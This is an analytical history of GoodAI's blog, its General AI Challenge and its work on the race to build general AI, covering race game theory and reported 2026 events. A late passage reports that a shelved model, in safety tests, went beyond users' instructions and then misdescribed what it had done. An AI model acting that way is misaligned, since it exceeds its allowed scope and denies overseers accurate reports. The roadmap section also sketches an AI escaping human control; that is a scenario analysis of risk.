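# The GoodAI blog on general AI and the race to build it

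## GoodAI, its blog and its first plan for general AI, 2014 to 2017

The game developer Marek Rosa founded GoodAI, a research company in Prague, in 2014 to build general AI, meaning AI that can learn and perform a broad range of intellectual tasks, as a person can. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built or trained for one task or domain. GoodAI's blog is a running record of the company's attempt to build general AI. From 2017 it also covered the AI race, the competition to build the first transformative AI system. This competition may tempt developers to neglect safety or keep the benefits for themselves.

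Rosa began as a programmer and later founded Keen Software House, an independent studio. Its best-known game, *Space Engineers*, had sold more than two million copies by 2017, according to the interview *GoodAI CEO Marek Rosa on the General AI Challenge* (Danaylov, 2017). Rosa wrote in *Announcing GoodAI* (2015) that the company began in January 2014 as a project inside the studio, with $10 million from him, and he made it public on 7 July 2015. The Next Web reported that the money was his own, earned by selling games. He ran both firms as chief executive. GoodAI had 15 computer scientists and engineers at the launch, according to MCV's *Space Engineers studio Keen launches AI firm GoodAI*, and about 30 researchers a year later.

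Rosa reasoned that once an AI could learn as well as a person, people could tell it to improve itself, and the improved system would then invent other technologies, advance the sciences and cure diseases. He expected it to be the last thing humans had to invent. The company hoped to build such an AI in as little as ten years, according to Radio Prague's *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1*. The results he could show in 2015 were far more modest, and were narrow AI by any definition, including his own. One agent had learned to play the video game Pong from screen pixels and reward signals, and another could complete a series of actions in a maze game to earn a delayed reward.

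His stated mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible", to help humanity and understand the universe. In a comment on the 2015 announcement, a reader objected that it would be irresponsible to use such a system for anything without careful thought about its motivations. *GoodAI One Year Later* (Rosa, 2016) reported that by the following summer an AI safety team was one of the company's four working groups. GoodAI was thus concerned with both speed and safety well before it took up the AI race as a subject.

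Rosa writes about both GoodAI and his games on his personal blog, "Need to create". GoodAI has a blog on its own site and used to have a page on Medium. Its blog archive includes Rosa's first-person announcement from 2015 and many short entries that refer readers to his posts. For the early years, Rosa's blog is the more useful record, partly because readers argued with him and his staff in the comments.

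In the summer of 2016 Rosa also proposed an AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI then founded. It was meant to collect the plans that different groups had published for reaching general AI, or for keeping humanity safe before and after its arrival, and to put them in a common form so that anyone could see where they agreed, where they differed and what research was missing. Rosa called these plans roadmaps. In the institute's later work on the race, a roadmap is a diagram of possible futures that shows how the decisions of companies, governments and others lead from one state of affairs to the next. The institute was meant to be independent, though GoodAI had founded it and it was to compare other groups' plans using GoodAI's terminology.

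### The 2016 framework

GoodAI set out its own plan in November 2016 in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016). Rosa and Feyereisl view most solvable problems as search problems, in which the difficulty is finding a good answer or course of action with limited time and resources. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that make this search narrower, more varied and better aimed. A skill is any assumption about a problem that helps do this, such as the ability to detect an edge in an image or use language. The definition seems to cover almost any useful behaviour, and they concede that it is very broad. They were mainly interested in how skills build on one another.

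The plan therefore centres on two methods. Gradual learning means using skills already learned to learn new ones faster. Guided learning means that a teacher who already has the skills decides what the system should learn next. Rosa and Feyereisl illustrate both with a newborn child whose task is to get to the airport. By trial and error alone, she will almost certainly fail, because there are far too many possible sequences of actions to explore. If her parents teach her to crawl, then to walk and to open doors, each lesson requires only a short search from what she can already do, and eventually so does the trip to the airport. The parents do not need to know about the airport in advance, because general skills are also useful for goals that nobody has set yet.

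GoodAI drew a safety argument from the same example. A system that has been taught a set of skills will probably combine them to reach a new goal before it invents a strategy from scratch, so it should be less likely to hit on a harmful one. The child walks to the airport because learning to fly would be much harder. GoodAI offered no experiment to support this argument, and in its own critique of the framework it acknowledged that relying on known skills also limits the system, since flying might be the better skill and a child who can always walk may never discover it.

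GoodAI intended to hard-code a small set of very general abilities, above all the ability to accumulate skills, and to teach the rest in a "School for AI", a simulated world with simplified physics and a planned curriculum. The system would first imitate simple skills under a direct error signal. It would then learn enough language for instructions and comments to replace most of that signal, and begin to explore by itself. At the last stage it would reach human level and go on improving itself. Rosa and Feyereisl listed several risks. Supervision might require more labour than anyone could supply. They also had no working theory for measuring how complex a task was, and no guarantee that the system would keep behaving sensibly once the reward signal fell away.

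### The first round of the General AI Challenge

The framework also proposed a public competition in gradual learning, and GoodAI opened one on 15 February 2017. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, Rosa (2017) announced a $5 million fund for a General AI Challenge that would run for many rounds over several years. "We hope that we get to general AI before the money runs out," he wrote. The six-month first round offered $50,000, with $30,000 for working agents and $20,000 for the best ideas.

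Entrants had to build an agent that could converse with a training environment. GoodAI adapted the environment from one by researchers at Facebook, and took the more advanced tasks from their paper, *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017). *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) gives the rules of the exchange. At every step the environment sends the agent one byte, in effect one character, together with a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and the agent sends one byte back. Nothing else passes between them, so the agent isn't told when one task ends and another begins.

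José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Technical University of Valencia who advised the challenge, explained the choice of such a bare world in a guest post published by Rosa (2017), *A blogpost about how the General AI Challenge is different*. If agents had to see and navigate, a change in the texture of a wall could make two identical tasks look less alike than two different tasks with the same wall. Nobody could then tell whether an agent had failed to transfer a skill or had merely failed to recognise the room.

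The tasks came in two groups, easy "micro-tasks" and harder "mini-tasks". In the simplest micro-task, the environment secretly picks one character from a small alphabet and rewards the agent whenever it sends that character. According to the General AI Challenge's code repository, an agent by default passes one instance of a task when it gives ten correct answers in a row before a time limit. The environment then starts a new instance with a different secret character, and the next task begins only after the agent passes several instances in a row. An agent that has learned the strategy tries the characters one by one and repeats whichever earns a reward, so with an alphabet of ten it needs at most nineteen answers. An agent that has not learned it must choose from 256 possible bytes, with no information that a fixed answer exists.

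A mini-task shows better what GoodAI meant by gradual. The environment sends, character by character, a line such as "description: AB and CF; verify: ABCFABAB." The agent has to reply "true" or "false". To get this right it must

1. split the description into its pieces, AB and CF, and remember them;
2. cut the test string into AB, CF, AB and AB;
3. check that every piece of the string is on the list;
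4. check that every piece on the list occurs in the string.

Here the answer is "true". If the agent gets it wrong, the environment signals the error and supplies the right answer. If "or" replaces "and", the fourth check is no longer needed. The string ABABAB, for example, satisfies "AB or CF" but not "AB and CF". An agent that has mastered the "or" tasks therefore has one new thing to learn when it moves on to the "and" tasks, instead of having to learn everything at once. Further tasks add "not", or ask the agent to produce a matching string of its own.

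The main prize was for speed of learning on tasks the entrants had never seen. Feyereisl and colleagues count the steps ρ(α, T) that an agent α needs to master a task T. Gradual learning should show up as

ρ(α after T₁ and T₂, T₃) < ρ(α, T₃),

that is, the agent masters a third task in fewer steps if it has already learned two others. It must not forget, either: after the third task, the steps it needs for the second may grow by no more than a constant factor. The authors admit that the inequality is only evidence of gradual learning and does not guarantee it. To win, an agent had to finish a secret curriculum within 24 hours, and in fewer steps than its rivals. Secrecy was there to defeat programmers who might simply write the answers to the public tasks into their agents.

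In the comments under the launch post, a programmer named Frank Buss predicted that no program would solve all the tasks. He compared learning from such sparse feedback to looking for a needle in a haystack the size of the universe, and said he had failed the simplest task himself until he read its code. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that the company had tried the curriculum on people. Some had failed to get through the initial tasks, but at least one person had solved each task. Baroni and colleagues had conjectured that existing methods would need astronomical numbers of examples to solve the mini-tasks.

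*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reported that September that more than 500 people from 56 countries had registered and sent in 13 submissions, eight of them with working agents. As the doubters had expected, none of the eight finished the secret curriculum. The best completed almost a quarter of the tasks, according to *Gradual learning*, GoodAI's full account of the round. The only prize left to award was for ideas, and all 13 submissions were eligible. The jury, which included Tomas Mikolov, one of the Facebook researchers behind the original tasks, found four designs too close to separate and none far enough along to deserve first place. It split the second prize of $7,000 among their designers: Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut with a robotics company; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer; Andreas Ipp, a physicist;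 and Susumu Katayama, an AI researcher. Ipp had the most points and also received a graphics card.

GoodAI's explanation focused on the design of the test. The secret curriculum included a "scrambler", added to encourage general solutions, which the company said made the evaluation significantly harder. It also said that the full range of 256 byte values had caused entrants needless technical trouble, that some of the earlier tasks had moved on to a new instance sooner than entrants would have liked, and that some agents had spent their whole 24 hours on the first task. These explanations are plausible. GoodAI also mentioned that it was considering new tests on people, "this time with scrambler", but gave this too little weight. It means that the company's evidence that the tasks were solvable came from an easier version than the one the agents faced.

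### The result and the 2016 plan

The round was a weak test of the framework. Rosa and Feyereisl had claimed that a learner who builds on earlier skills under guidance will outpace one who starts from nothing. Testing that claim would require giving the same agent the later tasks with and without the earlier ones and comparing the steps, as the inequality in the challenge paper prescribes. The jury did see some additional tests for gradual learning, but the headline result was the number of tasks completed, and an agent can fail to finish a curriculum for many reasons unrelated to whether step-by-step teaching works. Failure by entrants with limited time is also weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could have done. Del Campo Novales discovered the challenge two months before the deadline and put in almost 150 hours at weekends and in spare time.

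The round reflected worse on the practical side of the plan. GoodAI had hoped to hand its open problems to outsiders, but it had warned in the framework that this might be harder than expected and that a good curriculum might take too much work. Poliak told Buss that developing the right curriculum was "half of the problem", and that GoodAI had no sequence of lessons leading to some of the hardest sample tasks in its own specification. Feyereisl and colleagues proposed a way to measure each task's complexity, which would have shown whether the steps of the curriculum were in the right order, but they left the calculation for later. So when an agent got stuck, nobody could say with confidence whether the problem was the agent or the lesson.

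GoodAI planned a second attempt at gradual learning in 2018 and kept the unsolved tasks secret so that it could reuse them. In the meantime, it announced a round on avoiding the AI race. *General AI Challenge*, the company's summary of the whole competition, lists only the 2017 round and the one on the race. Rosa did not give up the larger aim, but in *Marek Rosa*, an interview with the Prague organisation prg.ai about eight years after he founded the company, he said that GoodAI still could not prove its vision correct.

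## Workshops and roadmaps on the race to general AI, 2017 and 2018

GoodAI began work on the AI race about three months after it opened the first prize round. On 29 May 2017 the AI Roadmap Institute brought six people together at GoodAI's offices in Prague to discuss how a race might arise. Most belonged to GoodAI or the institute, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

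Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues published the results that November in *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017). *Avoiding the Precipice* argues that the first general AI will give its owner a decisive lead, because its abilities will grow exponentially and rivals will struggle to catch up. Developers who expect this will race to be first. They may then stop prioritizing "lengthy and tedious AI safety work", and a system this powerful is more likely to cause a disaster if its developers have neglected safety. The paper concludes that people should act before a race begins.

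The paper gave no evidence that abilities would grow exponentially, but its argument doesn't require that. Developers will hurry if they believe that the winner takes everything, whether or not it is true, and the paper referred to an "apparent" winner-takes-all race. For the claim that racing leads developers to neglect safety, it relied on a mathematical model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

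### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

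In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 turn out to have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the outcome depends on what they know.

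If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s to the team, so it gains εs. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, so it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 0.5.

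If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium is s = x/2. The stronger team chooses 0.4 and wins.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team knows exactly how safe it can be without falling behind. The weaker team can score 0.6 by dropping every precaution, so the stronger team must also score 0.6. Its safety level is then 0.2, the size of its lead in capability.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster in this race | Average risk, e = 1 | Average risk, e = 0.5 |
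|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.4 | 60% | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 0.2 | 80% | 67% | 42% |

The averages, which cover all the capabilities the two teams might have, show that the 80% risk comes from a close contest. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.2, the leader could have kept a safety level of 0.6 with all information public, and the risk would have been only 40%. Openness about capability is dangerous when rivals are closely matched and hostile. When enmity falls to 0.5, public knowledge becomes safer on average than private knowledge, although ignorance is still safest. More competitors usually increase the risk. With e = 1 and no information, it rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

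These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real laboratories. The model also treats every precaution as a handicap, so it leaves out safety research that makes precautions easier to take and customers who prefer a reliable product. Openness in the model concerns who is ahead, so the model gives no reason to withhold a method for making AI safer. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can obstruct the trust teams need to reach agreements.

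### The remedies from Prague

Afanasjeva and colleagues knew of this result, and warned that some intuitive forms of cooperation might reduce safety. Their proposals mostly concerned safety research and trust. Companies would begin by cooperating where little money was at stake, for example by training researchers together, and move on to harder matters as trust grew. Alliances would stay open to newcomers, who could join by the same gradual route. An "AI safety helpline" would also offer any developer free, anonymous help without requiring them to reveal their project.

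The helpline is a good answer to one part of the problem, because a secretive developer could get safety advice without losing any competitive advantage. But since callers would be anonymous, nobody could check whether they had followed the advice, so the helpline would do little to reassure rivals.

To get around disagreement about timing, the authors also suggested planning for a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it would take between 15 and 400 years. Developers who expected it soon and those who expected it much later could still work together on problems that existing systems already had, such as bias and the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its answers. False alarms about its arrival could use up the trust that people would need when it was really close.

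None of this gives a determined competitor a reason to join. In *AI Race Avoidance*, Rosa (2017) asked what to do about developers who refuse to cooperate or are unknown to others, and how to make the winner keep earlier agreements. He left both questions to the prize round.

### Tokyo: guiding the race

On 13 October 2017, before GoodAI published the Prague argument, fourteen people revised it at a larger workshop in Tokyo. They included AI researchers from Japan, academics who studied AI risk, and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute. In their account of the meeting, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership now wanted to guide or manage the race rather than avoid it, and said that the prize round would probably need a new title. They wrote that competition can focus people's efforts and bring out the best solutions, while too much compromise can produce a result that nobody wanted.

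They added a second danger, that a small group would keep the benefits of the technology for itself. They also pointed out that a race doesn't require bad motives. One of their examples was an actor who wants to develop transformative AI as fast as possible to help humanity. Rosa had described GoodAI's mission in nearly the same way in 2015.

The Tokyo account describes two ways the race could go. In a "winner takes all" race, one actor gets years ahead of everyone else and holds a monopoly, much as Britain used its technological advantage to build an empire with about a quarter of the world's land and people by 1900. Alternatively, many actors of similar ability advance together in small steps, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in early space exploration. The outcome may depend on the form the technology takes. A single system that transforms society quickly favours a monopoly.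 If general AI is instead a "Swiss Army Knife", a collection of narrow systems, different owners may control different parts and power may be more balanced.

Rosa and colleagues thought a good future was one in which "it needs to be okay to come second in the race". Even a developer who expects to win may lose, so everyone has a reason to want tolerable terms for the losers. They suggested that developers write the rules as if they did not know whether they would be first, or even involved.

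This is the most useful idea from the two workshops. In the Oxford model, the payoff for coming second to a successful rival is 1 − e. Better terms for the loser therefore mean a lower e, and every figure in the table's last column is lower than the one beside it. But if the first general AI really does give its owner overwhelming power, nobody can force the owner to keep a promise made beforehand. The proposal works best when there are many similar competitors, which is also when it is least needed.

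The participants also worried about regulation. Rosa and colleagues wrote that alarming media coverage could lead to rules so strict that developers would ignore them and accept the penalties, much as bans on alcohol and gambling can drive both underground. They acknowledged that well-designed regulation can reduce harm, but thought that people were, for the moment, a greater risk than AI itself. GoodAI had an obvious interest in light regulation, and the account has no example of fear leading to excessive rules for AI.

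The autumn of 2026 is a partial test. After a wave of public alarm that September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described it as voluntary. The alarm did not lead directly to harsh federal rules. The US government had been tougher in June, before the alarm, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable model for a few weeks, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

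### Company C1

GoodAI had drawn a roadmap of the period around the arrival of general AI before the Prague meeting. In September 2018 it published an explanation, GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018). The diagram follows an imaginary company, C1, through three scenarios and colours the outcomes green, orange or red. One path leads from a reckless launch to a good outcome:

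1. C1 builds a general AI while its rivals are still working on theirs.
2. C1 worries that they will catch up. It deploys the system before it has established that it is safe, and loses control of it.
3. The system improves itself, but slowly enough for people to respond.
4. It disrupts the economy, and the groups it harms are driven to act. C1 joins them and others in a safety consortium.
5. The consortium develops safety measures and brings the system under control. Its members can then rebuild a powerful and safe general AI in the open.
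6. The public claims a share of the new wealth, perhaps through a universal basic income.

The outcome depends on the third step, which nobody decides. If the system improves itself too fast, humanity permanently loses control, even though C1 has made the same choices. The result may be a catastrophe, or a world in which some people merge with the AI and others are left behind.

In the second scenario, developers take safety seriously but keep most research private. They may eventually cooperate through a global body that GoodAI called "United AI", by analogy with the United Nations. If they work in secret instead, either several general AIs appear at about the same time or C1 has a monopoly. The owners of several AIs might fight for control or settle into a stable balance, as the great powers did after the Second World War. As a monopolist, C1 could conquer the world, share the benefits,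 keep them for itself, or even leave Earth without anyone noticing. In the third scenario, narrow AI gradually develops into general AI. A consortium on the safety of narrow AI gives companies time to learn to trust one another, although those that work only on general AI might be left out.

GoodAI concluded that collaboration, through a safety consortium or something closer, was one of the keys to avoiding disaster. The roadmap can't support this conclusion by itself. Good outcomes in it tended to involve consortia, but GoodAI had put the consortia on those paths itself, and it assigned no probabilities. The roadmap also gives only weak reasons to expect a consortium to form. In the first scenario, members join because a disaster has already happened. In the second, alliances at first "do not grow past superficial PR coalitions", and GoodAI expected something better to develop mainly because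 various actors were calling for it. GoodAI conceded that finding the right incentives to cooperate remained one of the biggest challenges.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 shows how far companies will go without such incentives. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Outside audits are worth having, but the accord is still far from United AI because its four steps do not include joint development or shared safety research, and every signatory is American.

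Theoretical work on incentives has made more progress. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would enforce common standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join to win premium government contracts, avoid exclusion from lucrative markets and get state help with the cost of compliance. This supplies the selfish motive missing from GoodAI's roadmap, though for the narrower purpose of making military AI recognisable, and a recognisable system may still be unsafe.

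### The assumptions of 2017, nine years on

The Tokyo account also lists assumptions about the race, each with at least one counter-assumption. Rosa and colleagues assumed that companies in 2017 were racing towards gradually better narrow AI and competing for talent. Possibly in 15 years, or about 2032, these companies would enter a widely recognised race for a general AI that improves itself, and the winner would take all.

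This recognition came years before the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in September 2026. He said that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). SiliconANGLE reported at the time that no laboratory had announced a recursively self-improving system, although Anthropic and OpenAI were already using AI to automate parts of model development.

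The best evidence on how much this automation matters comes from an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

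GoodAI's forecast of 15 years now looks too long, if anything. The "winner takes all" part of the forecast is still unresolved. Several leading companies are in a close race, as the Tokyo group hoped, but they are now building the self-improving systems that the group expected to end such a race.

Another pair of assumptions concerned whether general AI would need a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure, or only a few key insights, which might come from small groups, as Google's search engine had. Spending has since been much closer to the first assumption. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, according to Rugaber and colleagues. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November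 2026. By comparison, Rosa had founded GoodAI with $10 million.

Insights still matter. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Better research seems to be part of the explanation, but much of that research depends on AI models that only a rich company can train and run in quantity, so a small laboratory has little reason to hope it can win with one good idea.

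According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The Oxford model gives some support to this secrecy between close and hostile rivals, but it prevents outsiders from checking the conclusion.

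### Has competition cut safety work?

According to the Prague argument, safety will suffer once a race begins. Evidence for and against this appeared within a few weeks in September 2026.

Coxon, who had spent three years in research at Anthropic and OpenAI, said that both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. People who leave a company may have other grievances, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that the race might end in disaster. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, described a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. Anthropic had also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the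 risks of its models, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Huamani noted that the company's stated policy was to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that, in the tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

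The cancellation is a counterexample to the strongest version of the Prague argument, since a leading company in a fierce race ran safety tests and gave up a release because of them. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that competition leaves safety work with less time and influence than it would otherwise have. A company can also keep developing after it cancels a release, and Coxon's complaint was about development. His testimony and the dropped pledge fit the weaker claim, but neither measures how much safety work the race has displaced.

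### For and against racing

Rosa and colleagues defended competition because it brings out good solutions. The usual argument in Washington is that if general AI gives a decisive advantage, the United States must have it before China does. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps favors speed for a different reason. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before general AI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. In her view, a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period and give everyone the same expectations.

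Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that the pace itself is the danger. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as the systems become more powerful.

Kreps is mainly concerned with a war that begins in error, while Brundage also fears accidents and misuse. Transparency could make such a war less likely but, if the Oxford model is right about close and hostile rivals, could make accidents more likely. Kreps's case also depends on states being willing to reveal their progress during a race, and Anthropic's redactions give some reason to doubt that they would be.

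James Fearon, another contributor, disputes the premise about a decisive lead. He argues that no general AI could guarantee the success of a disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. If so, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade such a rival, and winning the race is worth less than the racers suppose. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so the mere fear that a rival is about to gain an AI capable of such a strike could provoke an attack.

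Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both joined calls for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had proposed in June that the industry slow down collectively, and by late September companies were discussing whether to audit one another, the Center for AI Safety reported. In the Oxford model, too, every team may prefer a safer race but still lose if it slows down alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could avoid this problem by agreement, and mutual audits would let each company check whether its rivals were keeping to one.

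## The 2018 prize for solving the AI race, and later posts on who controls AI

GoodAI asked the public how to reach such agreements and make them hold in the second round of its General AI Challenge, which ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. The round was called Solving the AI Race, a title that replaced AI Race Avoidance after the workshops. GoodAI warned that developers and other powerful parties might neglect safety procedures or agreements to use the technology sooner, and that a select few might keep benefits that should go to most people.

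According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, entrants could submit a policy for immediate use, an answer to one question about the race, a framework for analysing it, a roadmap, or a better way of approaching the whole problem. They had to summarise their proposal in two pages and could attach a text of any length. In all, 194 people from 41 countries registered, and GoodAI received 59 submissions. Its staff read them all and passed an anonymous shortlist to five judges: Danit Gal of Keio University, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft, Rodolfo Rosini of the start-up accelerator Zeroth.ai, and Rosa himself.

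The judges scored each entry from 0 to 3 for impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. Impact meant the potential to improve humanity's chances of a good future. Acceptance meant how likely the parties were to agree to the idea, for example by pledging publicly to carry it out. Integrity meant how ethical the idea was, and ideally it would put no one at a disadvantage.

On 18 July, Rosa (2018) announced in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that six entries would share $15,000, with $3,000 for each of the top three and $2,000 for each runner-up. The top three were by Kesavan Athimoolam, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and by Ehrik Aldana. The runners-up were David Klimek, Gordon Worley, and Morris Stuttard with Anastasia Slabukho. GoodAI's results page also lists Klimek among the top solutions, above a biography that belongs to Denkenberger. That listing must be a mistake,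 because four top prizes would have brought the total to $18,000.

Athimoolam, a freelancer who doubted that deep learning would lead to general AI, wrote about reducing the problems of the race. Klimek, a business consultant, offered a framework for managing the risks of AI as it emerged. Stuttard, a novelist and screenwriter, and Slabukho, a student of science-fiction writing, proposed a guild of AI engineers. The other three entries deal directly with incentives or with what to do when incentives fail.

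### Two states and an agreement

In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, Aldana (2018) considers when two states would keep to an agreement on AI safety. He expected governments to eventually take control of AI development, either directly or by closely regulating companies, with China and the United States in the lead. In his theory, each state can cooperate or defect by secretly running its own programme. A state's payoff is the benefit it expects from AI minus the harm.

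In one of his examples, each state thinks that an AI built under the agreement has a 90% chance of being beneficial and a 10% chance of being harmful. It puts both chances at 50% for an AI that either state builds alone. A beneficial AI is worth 10, and a harmful one is worth −9 to each state. Under the agreement, the states split the benefit equally.

- If both cooperate, each expects half of 0.9 × 10, minus 0.1 × 9, which is 3.6.
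- If one defects, it keeps the 3.6 and adds a secret programme worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 9, or 0.5. Its total is 4.1. The other state bears the danger of that programme without the benefit and gets 3.6 − 4.5 = −0.9.
- If both defect, each gets 5 from its own programme but bears the danger of two, so the result is 5 − 4.5 − 4.5 = −4.

Game theorists call this situation Chicken. Each state would most like to cheat while its partner cooperates, and the worst outcome for both is that both cheat. Aldana concludes that a rational state should expect to cooperate, which is too hopeful, because a state that is sure of its partner's cooperation gains 0.5 by cheating. If neither state chooses at random, the only stable outcomes are those in which one cheats and the other cooperates.

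Different numbers produce different games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each state gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In Deadlock, both states prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Aldana gets Deadlock when both states are optimistic, each giving a national programme a 70% chance of success and thinking the possible benefit is nearly twice the possible harm. He most wants a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is best for each state as long as the other cooperates too. He advises moving states towards it by convincing the public and political leaders that a harmful AI would be a catastrophe.

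This would work in the example. If the harm rises from 9 to 11, a secret programme is worth 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, so neither state wants one. The result is better than a Stag Hunt, because each state now does best to cooperate whatever the other does. Cooperating is also always the best choice under the numbers Aldana gives for his own Stag Hunt.

But the advice depends on which game the states are playing, and that depends on whether the harm is 9 or 11. Aldana concedes that even the states could hardly put figures on what they expect, so an adviser may not be able to tell which game it is. The formulas also assume that a state that defects keeps its full share of the agreement's benefits. If its partner could withhold that share, worth 4.5, the payoff from defecting would be −0.4 instead of 4.1. Aldana recommends enforcement for a Prisoner's Dilemma but leaves it out of the payoffs, where it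 would have made more difference than a moderate change of opinion.

His choice of two states still looks reasonable, because in 2025 Kreps and colleagues expected the race between the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, to intensify. But American companies are also racing one another, and a treaty between two governments would achieve little unless each could control its own developers.

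### A penalty of two trillion dollars

The competitors in Worley's entry are companies. He wrote the prize-winning version for general readers and turned it into an academic paper that autumn. The October draft, *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, describes a hypothetical race between two companies that each spend $1 trillion on building general AI, for a market worth $4 trillion. The first to finish takes the whole market and makes a profit of $3 trillion, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes a profit of $1 trillion.

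The companies could agree to tie and use the time to work on safety, but either could pretend to agree and race in secret. If its rival cooperates, a company makes $3 trillion by racing and $1 trillion by cooperating. If its rival races, it makes $1 trillion by racing and loses $1 trillion by cooperating. Racing is $2 trillion better in both cases, so only a penalty of more than $2 trillion would make cooperating more profitable.

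Worley wanted a self-regulatory organisation to impose it, meaning a voluntary body through which an industry sets rules for its own members, like those of American doctors and lawyers. It could inspect laboratories, write fines into contracts, organise public disapproval, share discoveries among members and require the shutdown of any general AI built outside the agreement. Worley expected to need several of these measures at once, in case some failed, and possibly help from governments and the United Nations. He also saw that such a body might shut out qualified researchers, or make the public think that more was being done about safety than was.

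One problem is that few companies could pay the $2 trillion penalty before winning the race, and a winner with general AI might be able to refuse. Companies also have no financial reason to create the body, because in Worley's game two companies that race earn as much as two that cooperate, and the danger falls on everybody else.

In a revision that November, Worley admitted there was little incentive to join. Industries usually regulate themselves when they fear that governments will do it for them, and in 2018 the public was more worried about biased algorithms than about general AI. He also replaced his round figures with estimates of $585 billion for the cost and $760 billion for the market, but forgot that both companies pay the full cost in a tie. With these figures, each would lose $205 billion if they cooperated successfully.

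Worley expected public opinion to change, and by September 2026 it had. But the White House accord signed that month includes no penalty like the one in his game.

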